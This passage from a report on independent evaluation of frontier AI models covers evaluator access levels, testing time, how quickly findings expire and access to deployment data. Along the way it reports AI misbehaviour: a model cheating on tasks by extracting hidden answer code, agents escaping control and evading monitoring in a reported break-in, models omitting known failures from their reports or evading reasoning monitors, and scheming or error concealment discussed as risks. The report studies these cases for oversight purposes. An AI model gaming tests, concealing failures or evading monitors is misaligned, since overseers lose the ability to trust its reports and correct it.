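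- AL1, which they equate with best practice, combines black-box access with basic information. Evaluators can query several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the reasoning and switch off the classifiers. They also learn the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which sensitive topics the training covered, and how the safeguards work. This level may suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
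- AL2, the state of the art, adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. It may suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- AL3, the more innovative level, adds full access to the internals, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal reports and transcripts. It may suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

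All three levels include the Code's usual minimum of 20 business days, and AL3 requires more. METR had half that minimum for Mythos 5.1, so its evaluation time fell short even of AL1. But METR interviewed an employee, which is not listed under any of the levels.

The mapping is the researchers' reading of the Code, not the EU's, and they concede that others may read it differently. The Code defines best practice partly by what developers already accept, so if developers all offered less access, the level considered "appropriate" could fall too. The researchers think AL2 is clearly feasible today because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing safeguards, such as restricted interfaces and non-disclosure agreements, can probably handle any that remain.

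AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about the training process and data, the developer's earlier test results and any known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. The standard also says that the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. It supplies a transparency checklist to publish with the results, and METR included one in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

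Because the wording is flexible, a test of whether a chatbot is rude doesn't require white-box access. But people can also disagree about what is "sufficient", and the developer usually wins such disputes because it controls the model. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds many loopholes in the standard, but nearly all of them concern conflicts of interest.

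The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for firmer terms for evaluators who work inside companies. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for them to have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff, and funding that will continue even if their findings embarrass the company. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, face no retaliation for choosing reasonable methods, and disclose their methods, their access and the terms of their engagement.

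### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what an evaluator receives, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how far a reader can trust the evaluator's conclusion about a company. Higher AALs require more access, but also more time, more people and less reliance on what the company says.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
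|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, reasoning traces, written statements and some interviews | Abilities that are hard to bring out, practice that differs from policy, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, records of computing use, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
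| AAL-3, high | White-box access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

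Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are loose guesses, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments beginning soon.

The biggest step in practice is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that they repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-2 auditors also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

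AAL-3 removes the need for most of that trust. Auditors would track the company's computing power closely enough to notice an undisclosed major training run. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is determined to cheat, and would probably need government involvement. It might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 had some features of AAL-2, including a confidential risk report and extensive non-public data. But it focused on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, a much narrower scope than an audit of the whole company.

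The two scales also define the same terms differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind a model's probabilities, in black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box. If evaluators report only that they had "black-box access", readers can't be sure whether they saw logits.

### Checking one claim at each level

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. For example, a developer might claim that "this model was not trained to hide errors".

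If a developer says it did not train its model to conceal things, the evaluator should first ask whether that means nobody at the company intended to teach concealment or nothing in the training rewarded it. The second claim is much stronger. For instance, a developer might reward a coding model whenever it reports success, and so unintentionally teach it to keep quiet about failures.

With access only to outputs, the evaluator could give the model impossible programming tasks and count how often it reports success anyway. A high count would show that the model hides errors, but not that training caused this behaviour. A low count would be mildly reassuring, unless the model recognised that it was being tested.

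The rest of AL1 would help evaluators find out why the model hides errors. If it hid few errors at an early checkpoint and many at a later one, evaluators would suspect the training in between. The reasoning traces might show that the model noticed a failed test and decided to leave it out of its report, which would distinguish concealment from an honest mistake.

At AL2, the evaluator could compare the probabilities the model assigns to "all tests passed" and "one test failed" after a real failure, which would reveal even a slight tendency to conceal failures. Fine-tuning could show how little extra training it takes to elicit this behavior. At AL3, a probe might find that the network still represents the error internally when the model's report omits it. These results would be strong evidence about the current model, but only indirect evidence about how the developer trained it.

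That requires access to the training examples and the rules the developer used to reward answers, which could refute the claim outright. Documents and interviews could show whether anyone knew about the problem, which matters for the weaker reading. But if the company chose which records to hand over, as it could at AAL-1 and to some extent at AAL-2, the evaluator could honestly conclude only that it found no such training in the records it saw. The evaluator would need the full accounting of AAL-3 to say that no such training took place, and AAL-4 to say so about a company that might be lying.

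Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out that an evaluator with excellent access can still ask the wrong question or run a poor test.

### Developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share, including the risk of theft. Researchers have reconstructed parts of models from an interface's outputs, and log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its design. Activations and gradients (which measure how small changes inside the network would affect its output) could reveal more, perhaps even the weights.

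Developers usually keep the model on their own servers, which prevents straightforward copying. Evaluators can still run many internal tests through a restricted interface or on the company's premises. Slow reconstruction of the model is harder to rule out, but it generally takes many queries, and the developer can log them all. Strict query limits would also help, but they would make the evaluation worse.

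Another objection is that evaluators would learn dangerous things. A helpful-only model could assist a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack, and test transcripts may name specific pathogens or describe working attacks on the safeguards. Proposed remedies include background checks, escorted visits and reading rooms that documents never leave. Each person would see only what their task requires, through accounts that expire automatically. Companies could reserve the most hazardous reports for evaluators with strong security of their own.

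Government institutes show that this kind of sharing can work. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with details of the design and known weaknesses. A small non-profit may find the same security requirements expensive, and somebody has to decide which evaluators pass the vetting. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the EU's AI Office held on that question. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, on how to make access secure.

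Trade secrets are the hardest of these problems. An evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, even under a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the team, on site and under stricter terms, or having an AI system summarise it for them. Cryptographic tools may eventually help. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. But such tools are still too slow for routine use on large models.

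Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage these risks, since banks, drug makers and others already open sensitive records to outsiders. The comparison is convincing for documents and interviews but weaker for white-box access, because a stolen model could be worth far more than a stolen set of accounts, and hardly anyone has tried the safeguards on a frontier model.

Even if perfect safeguards settled what evaluators may see, they would leave open what evaluators may tell the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives chosen evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

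In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

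That is considerably better than silent editing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about it. Outside experts cannot offer a better interpretation of evidence they haven't seen. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect critical interests, but it counts intellectual property among those interests. Anthropic could probably have made many of the same cuts under that rule, though it would eventually have had to restore them.

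## How much time evaluators get and how soon findings expire

The EU Code's usual minimum for testing time is 20 business days, or about four weeks. Most outside evaluators whose testing time is public had half that or less.

### Testing windows in 2025 and 2026

METR had four weeks to evaluate GPT-5, according to the copy of its report in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. A year later, it had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 and called that evaluation "preliminary" (METR, 2026).

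| Model | Released | Evaluators | Testing time | Share of the EU's 20 days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint | A quarter | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | A quarter | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | All | Longterm Wiki |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo and the UK institute | Less than a week | Under a quarter | Charnock and colleagues |
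| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Half | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Half | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Half | METR |

These windows have not clearly grown, since the longest dates from August 2025. But five of the seven cases are METR's, so they may not be typical, and METR gave no length for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, lists the government's CAISI, as well as the private groups METR and Apollo, among the evaluators that lack the time for rigorous testing.

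### What a short window rules out

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can find obvious problems using ordinary prompts and public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build special software for the model to work with, or repeat tests that went wrong.

METR sent OpenAI a draft report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, ten days after first receiving a checkpoint. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. That left METR two days to repeat the tests and write up the results before it sent the draft on 14 November.

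New tests take much longer than that. METR rates its tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which it mostly measures by hiring people to do them. Someone therefore has to spend at least 20 hours on a new 20-hour task before a model's result on it can be compared with the rest. In November 2025, METR had very few tasks that long.

Repeated runs matter because a model may fail a task once and pass it the next time. METR gave the final Codex-Max two attempts at each of two very long tasks, and it failed every attempt. A model that succeeds at a task half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. METR also had three failed attempts at each task from an earlier checkpoint. If both versions succeeded half the time, they would fail all five attempts at a task about 3% of the time.

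Unexpected model behavior can use up an evaluator's remaining time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust and based its conclusion partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. With more time, METR might have repaired the tasks or written new ones, though it did not attribute the problem to the schedule.

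Longer windows have a drawback too. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the evaluator tests something different from what customers get.

### The case against testing only the final checkpoint

Giving evaluators more time doesn't help if they start after the harm has happened. In September 2026, Apollo Research warned that models could cause damage inside the company developing them before release. Its examples were a misaligned model that runs itself there without permission and one that tampers with the training of its successor. An evaluator who first sees the model shortly before launch would be too late to prevent either.

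The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is good evidence for the point about timing. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot its agents' activity. The earliest was in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, after those first signs but before the break-in. METR counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments as reassuring, but warned in the same report that traditional pre-release testing cannot show whether models are merely learning to evade that monitoring.

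Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) also argues for third-party assessments during training because of the risk of "scheming", when a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developer. A final checkpoint could escape detection if it misbehaved only when nobody could catch it and researchers couldn't interpret its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do. An earlier checkpoint might be worse at hiding its scheming.

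The developer might also remove the warning signs by accident. Suppose it repeatedly notices alarming reasoning during training and adds examples of nicer reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but together they could teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning while keeping the same goal. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and review a log of the developer's corrections.

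This second argument is more speculative. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in practice, so nobody knows how best to test for one. The argument about internal deployment is much stronger and doesn't depend on scheming. Final tests are still useful even if both arguments are right, because the danger from malicious customers depends on the model and safeguards they receive.

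### Delay and cost

The main practical objection to longer testing is that it delays releases. Evaluators need a final or nearly final model, so each extra day of testing can postpone the launch by a day. Developers must also assign staff to supervise the work and answer questions.

Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, counted four Google model releases in seven weeks. Evaluating four models one after another, with 20 business days for each, would take sixteen weeks. The evaluations could overlap, but evaluators would then need several teams, and METR and Apollo are small.

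Apollo argues that outside evaluation shouldn't slow releases, because outsiders can assess a model during training. A developer could start immediately by running an evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and returning the transcripts. This answers the objection about delay well for part of the work, but evaluators can't test the final safeguards until those exist. Still, when a company's staff use a model for weeks before launch, outsiders could test it during those weeks without delaying the launch.

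### Why findings expire

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that an AI system may change soon after the evaluator has finished, whereas a financial auditor examines a fixed set of books at one point in time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks".

The most obvious reason findings expire is the release of a new model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The last two came out 16 business days apart, which is less time than the EU's Code recommends for a single evaluation.

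Behaviour changed over those eleven weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through OpenAI's findings. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI also found them easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards), and adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Apollo and the UK institute had both evaluated the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, but their results would not necessarily have applied to its successor.

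Safeguards also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false alarms, so a test from launch week may overstate how strict the later safeguards are. OpenAI published an update document on GPT-5.6 in August, with its own evaluations of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, only weeks after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

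Tools can make a large difference to results even when the model stays the same. METR estimated Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with its own agent software but at under an hour with OpenAI's Codex software, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. UK AISI recommends new tests after a developer adds features such as web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or fine-tuning for customers. A finding can also expire when the developer has changed nothing, because, as UK AISI points out, other people's research can bring out new abilities in an existing model.

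Evaluators can reduce the problems caused by expiring findings by stating what those findings cover. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* limits its conclusions, in a footnote, to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes Claude Mythos Preview. For Codex-Max, METR limited its forecast to six months and assumed no sudden break in the trend. The forecast's worst case was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The June estimate of about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with that forecast, though METR has little confidence in the estimate.

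Publication can also lag behind the work. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September but published them on 9 November, 47 days later. By then it had published a newer assessment based on far more internal information, and it referred readers to that. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

### How much can change between reviews

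METR's latest estimate of AI progress gives a rough idea of how quickly reviews become outdated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/3.6 over *m* months.

Six months contain 1.67 doublings, which makes the horizon about 3.2 times as long, and a year contains 3.33, which makes it about ten times as long. If the best model at one review could complete ten-hour tasks half the time, the best model six months later would complete 32-hour tasks equally often, and the best a year later would do the same with 100-hour tasks. The horizon would grow by about 35% even in the 47 days between METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 and their publication.

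These results depend heavily on the doubling time. In November 2025, METR was still comparing a longer-term doubling time of seven months with a recent one of four. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow 1.8-fold between six-monthly reviews and 3.3-fold between annual ones.

The calculation measures capability rather than risk, so a tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean a model is ten times as dangerous. METR's tasks are largely about software, and in its experience AI agents do worse in messy real situations than on such tests. Risk also depends on safeguards, who can use the model and what it tends to do. It might barely change over several doublings of the horizon, then jump when a model becomes able to complete a whole cyberattack alone. The calculation is a good reason to check again sooner, but regulators can't use it to work out how much danger has built up in the meantime.

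### Three schedules for testing

| Schedule | Most likely to catch | Most likely to miss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each release | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the version customers will get | Harm during training or internal use, and changes after release | The work grows with the number of releases |
| At fixed intervals | Lasting problems in the company, such as poor monitoring | Models and safeguards that change between reviews | Findings may be months out of date |
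| Continuously, with triggers for re-testing | Sudden changes at any stage | Changes that no trigger covers | Evaluators need lasting access and prompt warning |

Testing before each release gives outsiders the best chance to influence a launch. But the developer decides whether a release counts as a new model or a small update. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, got an addendum to an earlier system card. If only major releases required outside tests, companies would have a reason to describe more releases as minor.

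Evaluations held at fixed intervals do not depend on launch dates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broad risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October. Such reviews can cover internal models and company practices that no release would bring to an outsider's attention. Fixed dates also suit audit laws, because anyone can see whether a company has missed one. Their weakness is that models become more capable between reviews, which matters much more when assessing a model's hacking ability than when assessing the company's rules on who may stop a launch.

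Under a continuous schedule, evaluators would keep their access and look more closely when something important happened. UK AISI suggests testing again when a model beats the previous best on general capability benchmarks, even if it is still in training. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches a dangerous capability threshold or a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. These triggers would let evaluators skip minor updates and spend their limited time on larger changes.

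Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators review governance and safety culture periodically, investigate new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes quickly. This combination is the most sensible plan because each part of a company would be checked about as often as it changes. It is also the hardest to arrange. Agreements for continuous access are new, and the one described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers six evaluators at OpenAI for four months.

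Triggers also depend on information the developer sees first, such as benchmark scores from a model in training. Triggers based on harm to users would need usage records, which evaluators may get late or not at all. The developer will still decide when outside testing happens unless the agreement defines the triggers in advance and gives evaluators the relevant data directly.

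## Data on how AI systems are used in the real world

Deployment data records how people use an AI system and what happens as a result. Evaluators need it to notice when a released model is harming people. Developers and their customers hold a great deal of this data, but outsiders see very little of it.

| Kind of record | Example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | A user's questions and a chatbot's answers | The company that runs the chatbot |
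| Agent logs | The commands an AI agent ran and the reasoning it wrote | The company that runs the agent |
| Safeguard triggers | An alert that a filter blocked a request about explosives | Whoever runs the filter, often the developer |
| Complaints | A job applicant's appeal against an automated rejection | The organisation that made the decision |
| Incident records | An engineer's report that an agent deleted files | The company where it happened |
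| Outcomes | Whether a patient who followed a chatbot's advice recovered | Hospitals, employers, the users themselves, or nobody |

### Questions that laboratory tests cannot answer

A laboratory test can show that a chatbot will encourage a user's delusions under certain conditions, but not how many users encounter those conditions in an ordinary week. In the *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for measurements of how often AI-generated sexual abuse material harms children, and for real-world trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, with a gradual rollout as in clinical trials. The document has more than 100 contributors, including staff of frontier developers and government institutes, so support for gathering this evidence extends beyond the industry's critics.

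Deployment data can also show which groups a system's errors harm most. A hiring system that wrongly rejects 2% of applicants overall might wrongly reject 11% of a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants, and 1% of everyone else. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited a public employment agency's system using five years of real decisions, and compared demographic groups at each stage of recruitment and over time.

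Records of real-world use help evaluators find out whether laboratory results hold in practice. Earlier research on Germany's employment service used real administrative data, but the models it evaluated were never deployed. Such a study can estimate how a model would sort jobseekers, but not what caseworkers would do with its advice.

Researchers can rarely establish cause from logs alone. Someone whose depression worsened after months of talking to a chatbot may have started talking to it because the depression was already getting worse. Researchers would need a trial or a good comparison group to tell whether the chatbot made the depression worse.

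### Who holds the records

Kalkar and colleagues distinguish between upstream and downstream information. Upstream information covers how the developer built and tested the model, and the developer holds it. Downstream information covers what happens in use, including operating logs, complaints, incidents and how staff oversee the system. Different deployers hold different parts of it, and often nobody collects it. Kalkar and colleagues say this tends to be true even when a developer offers its own model to the public.

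Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic assistant from a software company that built it on a frontier model. The model's developer may be able to see the requests that reach the model. The software company knows what instructions its product added. Only the hospital knows whether the doctor followed the advice and what happened to the patient. An evaluator studying whether the assistant harms patients needs records from all three.

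Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency shows that such records are hard to get but can reveal error rates that tests on invented claims could not. In October 2013 it deployed MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' filings and flagged suspected fraud. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026).

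But Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on research by Escher, Banovic and Green, report that the agency depended on outside developers at FAST Enterprises to answer data requests about its system. The agency failed to give the auditor credible, complete and timely data, which impeded later audits.

WKAR (2023) reported that in January 2023 the director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency accused the state auditor's office of changing the scope of an audit and penalising the agency for not providing data it was still working through. But in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023), the agency promoted a $78 million replacement system partly because it would give the agency easier access to its own data. If an organisation can't readily extract its own records, even a state auditor will struggle to get them.

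### Privacy, contracts and deletion

The best reason for withholding conversation logs is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Deleting names from a log doesn't make it anonymous, because what they describe may still identify them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for giving personal data to an outsider, and should share no more than the purpose requires.

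These protections can make an evaluation less accurate. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two algorithms, one that predicted reoffending and one that predicted healthcare coverage. The task was simply to measure whether an algorithm treated groups differently, but cutting down and anonymising the individual records greatly increased the auditors' errors and made some assessments unreliable.

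Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of one group and 15% of another. If an auditor receives 200 records from each group, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the auditor could easily mistake the real 5-point gap for chance. With 5,000 records from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points and the gap is unmistakable. A company that shares only a small sample to protect its users may therefore also hide discrimination, even unintentionally.

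A developer may also have promised its business customers by contract not to share their data, and those customers may have made promises to their own users. An evaluator would then need permission from several parties, any of which could refuse. The software company in the hospital example might be willing to cooperate but have no right to share anything useful.

Companies may also delete usage records before evaluators can study them. The GDPR generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and users can often ask for earlier deletion, but some harms take months to appear. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) warns that information about use and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Keeping all records for longer would help evaluators, but it would also expose more private conversations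 if a company were hacked. A company could instead keep a protected random sample for longer, if the law and its contracts allow it.

### Secrecy and the missing right of access

Usage records also contain trade secrets. They can reveal a company's customers, the instructions its products give the model and what triggers its safeguards. Some of this is worth protecting, but courts have not always accepted secrecy as a reason to withhold records. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about how Idaho calculated disabled people's care budgets, the court rejected the argument that general descriptions were enough. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, the court ordered disclosure of the training data, the formula's weights and each participant's inputs and outputs. It also ordered the state to redesign the tool and test it regularly.

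Outside evaluators usually have no such power. They can get records through a court only after somebody sues, and lawsuits are slow. The Michigan system began operating in 2013, but a class action over it did not settle until 2024, for $20 million covering about 3,000 people. A separate suit against the private contractors produced the most extensive record of evidence. It settled in 2023 for $180,000, split among four people.

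Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitration authority to settle disputes over access. The evaluator would state in advance which records it needed and why, the company could propose alternatives, and the authority would make a binding decision. If records were still missing, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding them. Kalkar and colleagues would also require developers to give upstream information to evaluators of deployed systems. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give some information to companies that build on them, but not to independent evaluators. The proposal is sensible, but arbitration wouldn't help where a company had never made the records.

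### Incompatible formats and late data

One company might log every blocked request as an incident while another logs only those that staff have confirmed, so their totals could not be compared directly. In July 2026 METR asked AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Systematic logging would help even if outsiders saw only a fraction of the logs.

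A company could still game its reports if they followed a common format. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model continuous auditing as a game in which the auditor commits to a checking policy and the company adapts to it over many rounds. The company can delay reporting bad outcomes, exploit the fact that some users drop out of long studies, or choose the most flattering of several plausible definitions. It can also misstate its figures by less than their normal variation. If the true error rate moves up or down by half a point each month, the auditor is unlikely to notice a reported rate that is a third of a point too low. Burnat and Davidson find that an auditor who allows for such noise but never changes policy can't always close gaps in both the coverage and the detail of reports at the same time.

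No law can entirely remove the delay in getting usage data, because nobody can collect records of public use until a model is in public use. Publication adds to the delay. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) covers conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 and was published on 24 March, 40 days after the last of them. The delay matters less for tracking slow changes, such as which professions use AI, than for detecting a new kind of fraud or a failing safeguard, when an evaluator would need the data within days.

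### Why compliance records can mislead evaluators

Even complete and timely records may not measure what an evaluator wants to know. Lin and colleagues make this argument using self-driving cars, for which American regulators have required public reports for years. Companies testing in California have had to report each "disengagement", roughly when the car stops driving itself and a human takes over. People have used the totals to rank companies, but the state designed the reports only to record each company's testing. One company may test on quiet roads and another in busy city traffic. The reports also left out simulations, private roads and testing in other states.

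Lin and colleagues identify several ways records can fail to support a claim. The recorded event may be a poor measure of the ability in question, since a company might disengage its system often because it is cautious. The records may omit the number of opportunities for failure. The system may have operated in unusually easy conditions. Whoever collected the records also decided what to log and how to classify it.

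The most common problem with incident counts is that they leave out how much each system was used. The federal government collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, but the raw counts don't account for how far each company's cars drove. The same problem would arise with chatbots. Suppose one company records 300 conversations about suicide that its chatbot handled badly, and another records 100. If the first company had 30 million conversations and the second had 5 million, the rates are 10 and 20 per million, so the company with fewer cases did worse. This comparison assumes that both companies were equally good at finding bad cases.

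Safeguard triggers are an especially poor guide to how common a harm is. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of dangerous conversations but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it will correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990. An evaluator who counted triggers would estimate 10,890 dangerous conversations when there were only 1,000. The company may not mind, because a filter that errs on the side of caution can still work well.

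The people best placed to correct such errors are usually the least independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. An analysis compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. This is much better evidence than a raw crash count, and it was possible because Waymo knew its own mileage. But Waymo also had an interest in the result, and its involvement gave it influence over the comparison. The mileage was also too small to show a difference in rare, severe crashes, which takes hundreds of millions of miles.

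Lin and colleagues would let operators take part, since excluding them would often make a rigorous evaluation impossible. They propose an "evaluation contract", written before anyone interprets the data. It would define the claim, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how the operator collected the records, and who had access to them. Outsiders would repeat the analysis where they could.

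The argument is persuasive, but it is conceptual and rests on one industry. Nobody has yet shown that such a contract works for chatbots. Writing one for them may be harder because a crash is obvious, while the harm from bad advice may come long after the conversation ends and leave no trace in the log. The contract would also make the operator's influence easier to see but would not remove it.

### Usage studies published by developers

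Most of what the public knows about how people use chatbots comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic uses a system called Clio, which it introduced in 2024, to analyse users' conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries and names each group. To protect privacy, it discards groups below a minimum size. Anthropic's staff can then study patterns without reading individual chats.

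The company uses this approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models at work and elsewhere. The March 2026 report drew on one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Each report relied on a sample from a single week until Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), when the company began sampling some conversations every day and linked a survey of users to their usage data. Daily samples should make it easier to spot sudden changes, and the survey records what users think happened, which logs don't show.

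OpenAI publishes comparable research. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers on a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. They studied users' jobs and education through a "data clean room", a secure system that let them analyse totals for categories of user without exposing individual records. OpenAI now updates its figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data*, last updated on 26 October 2026, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026.

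Outsiders can check whether these reports are consistent with each other and with independent surveys, but they can't check the underlying numbers. Without the conversations, they can't draw another sample or find out how often the classifiers were wrong. According to OpenAI's *Data download*, even the company's own researchers see only the classifiers' results, not the messages, after software has removed personal details from the text. This protects privacy, but it means that a systematic error in a classifier might go unnoticed.

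In its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) measured how successful Claude was by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. This is a reasonable way to process a huge number of conversations, but it provides weak evidence about failures that Claude can't recognise, such as a confident mistake in a field where it lacks knowledge.

The studies also leave out a lot of AI use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only accounts that individuals generally manage, and organisations have a separate page. The Economic Index covers Anthropic's own app and API, but not the use of Claude through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, as PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* points out. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to learn much from either set of figures about how a bank or hospital uses a model it reaches through a third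 party.

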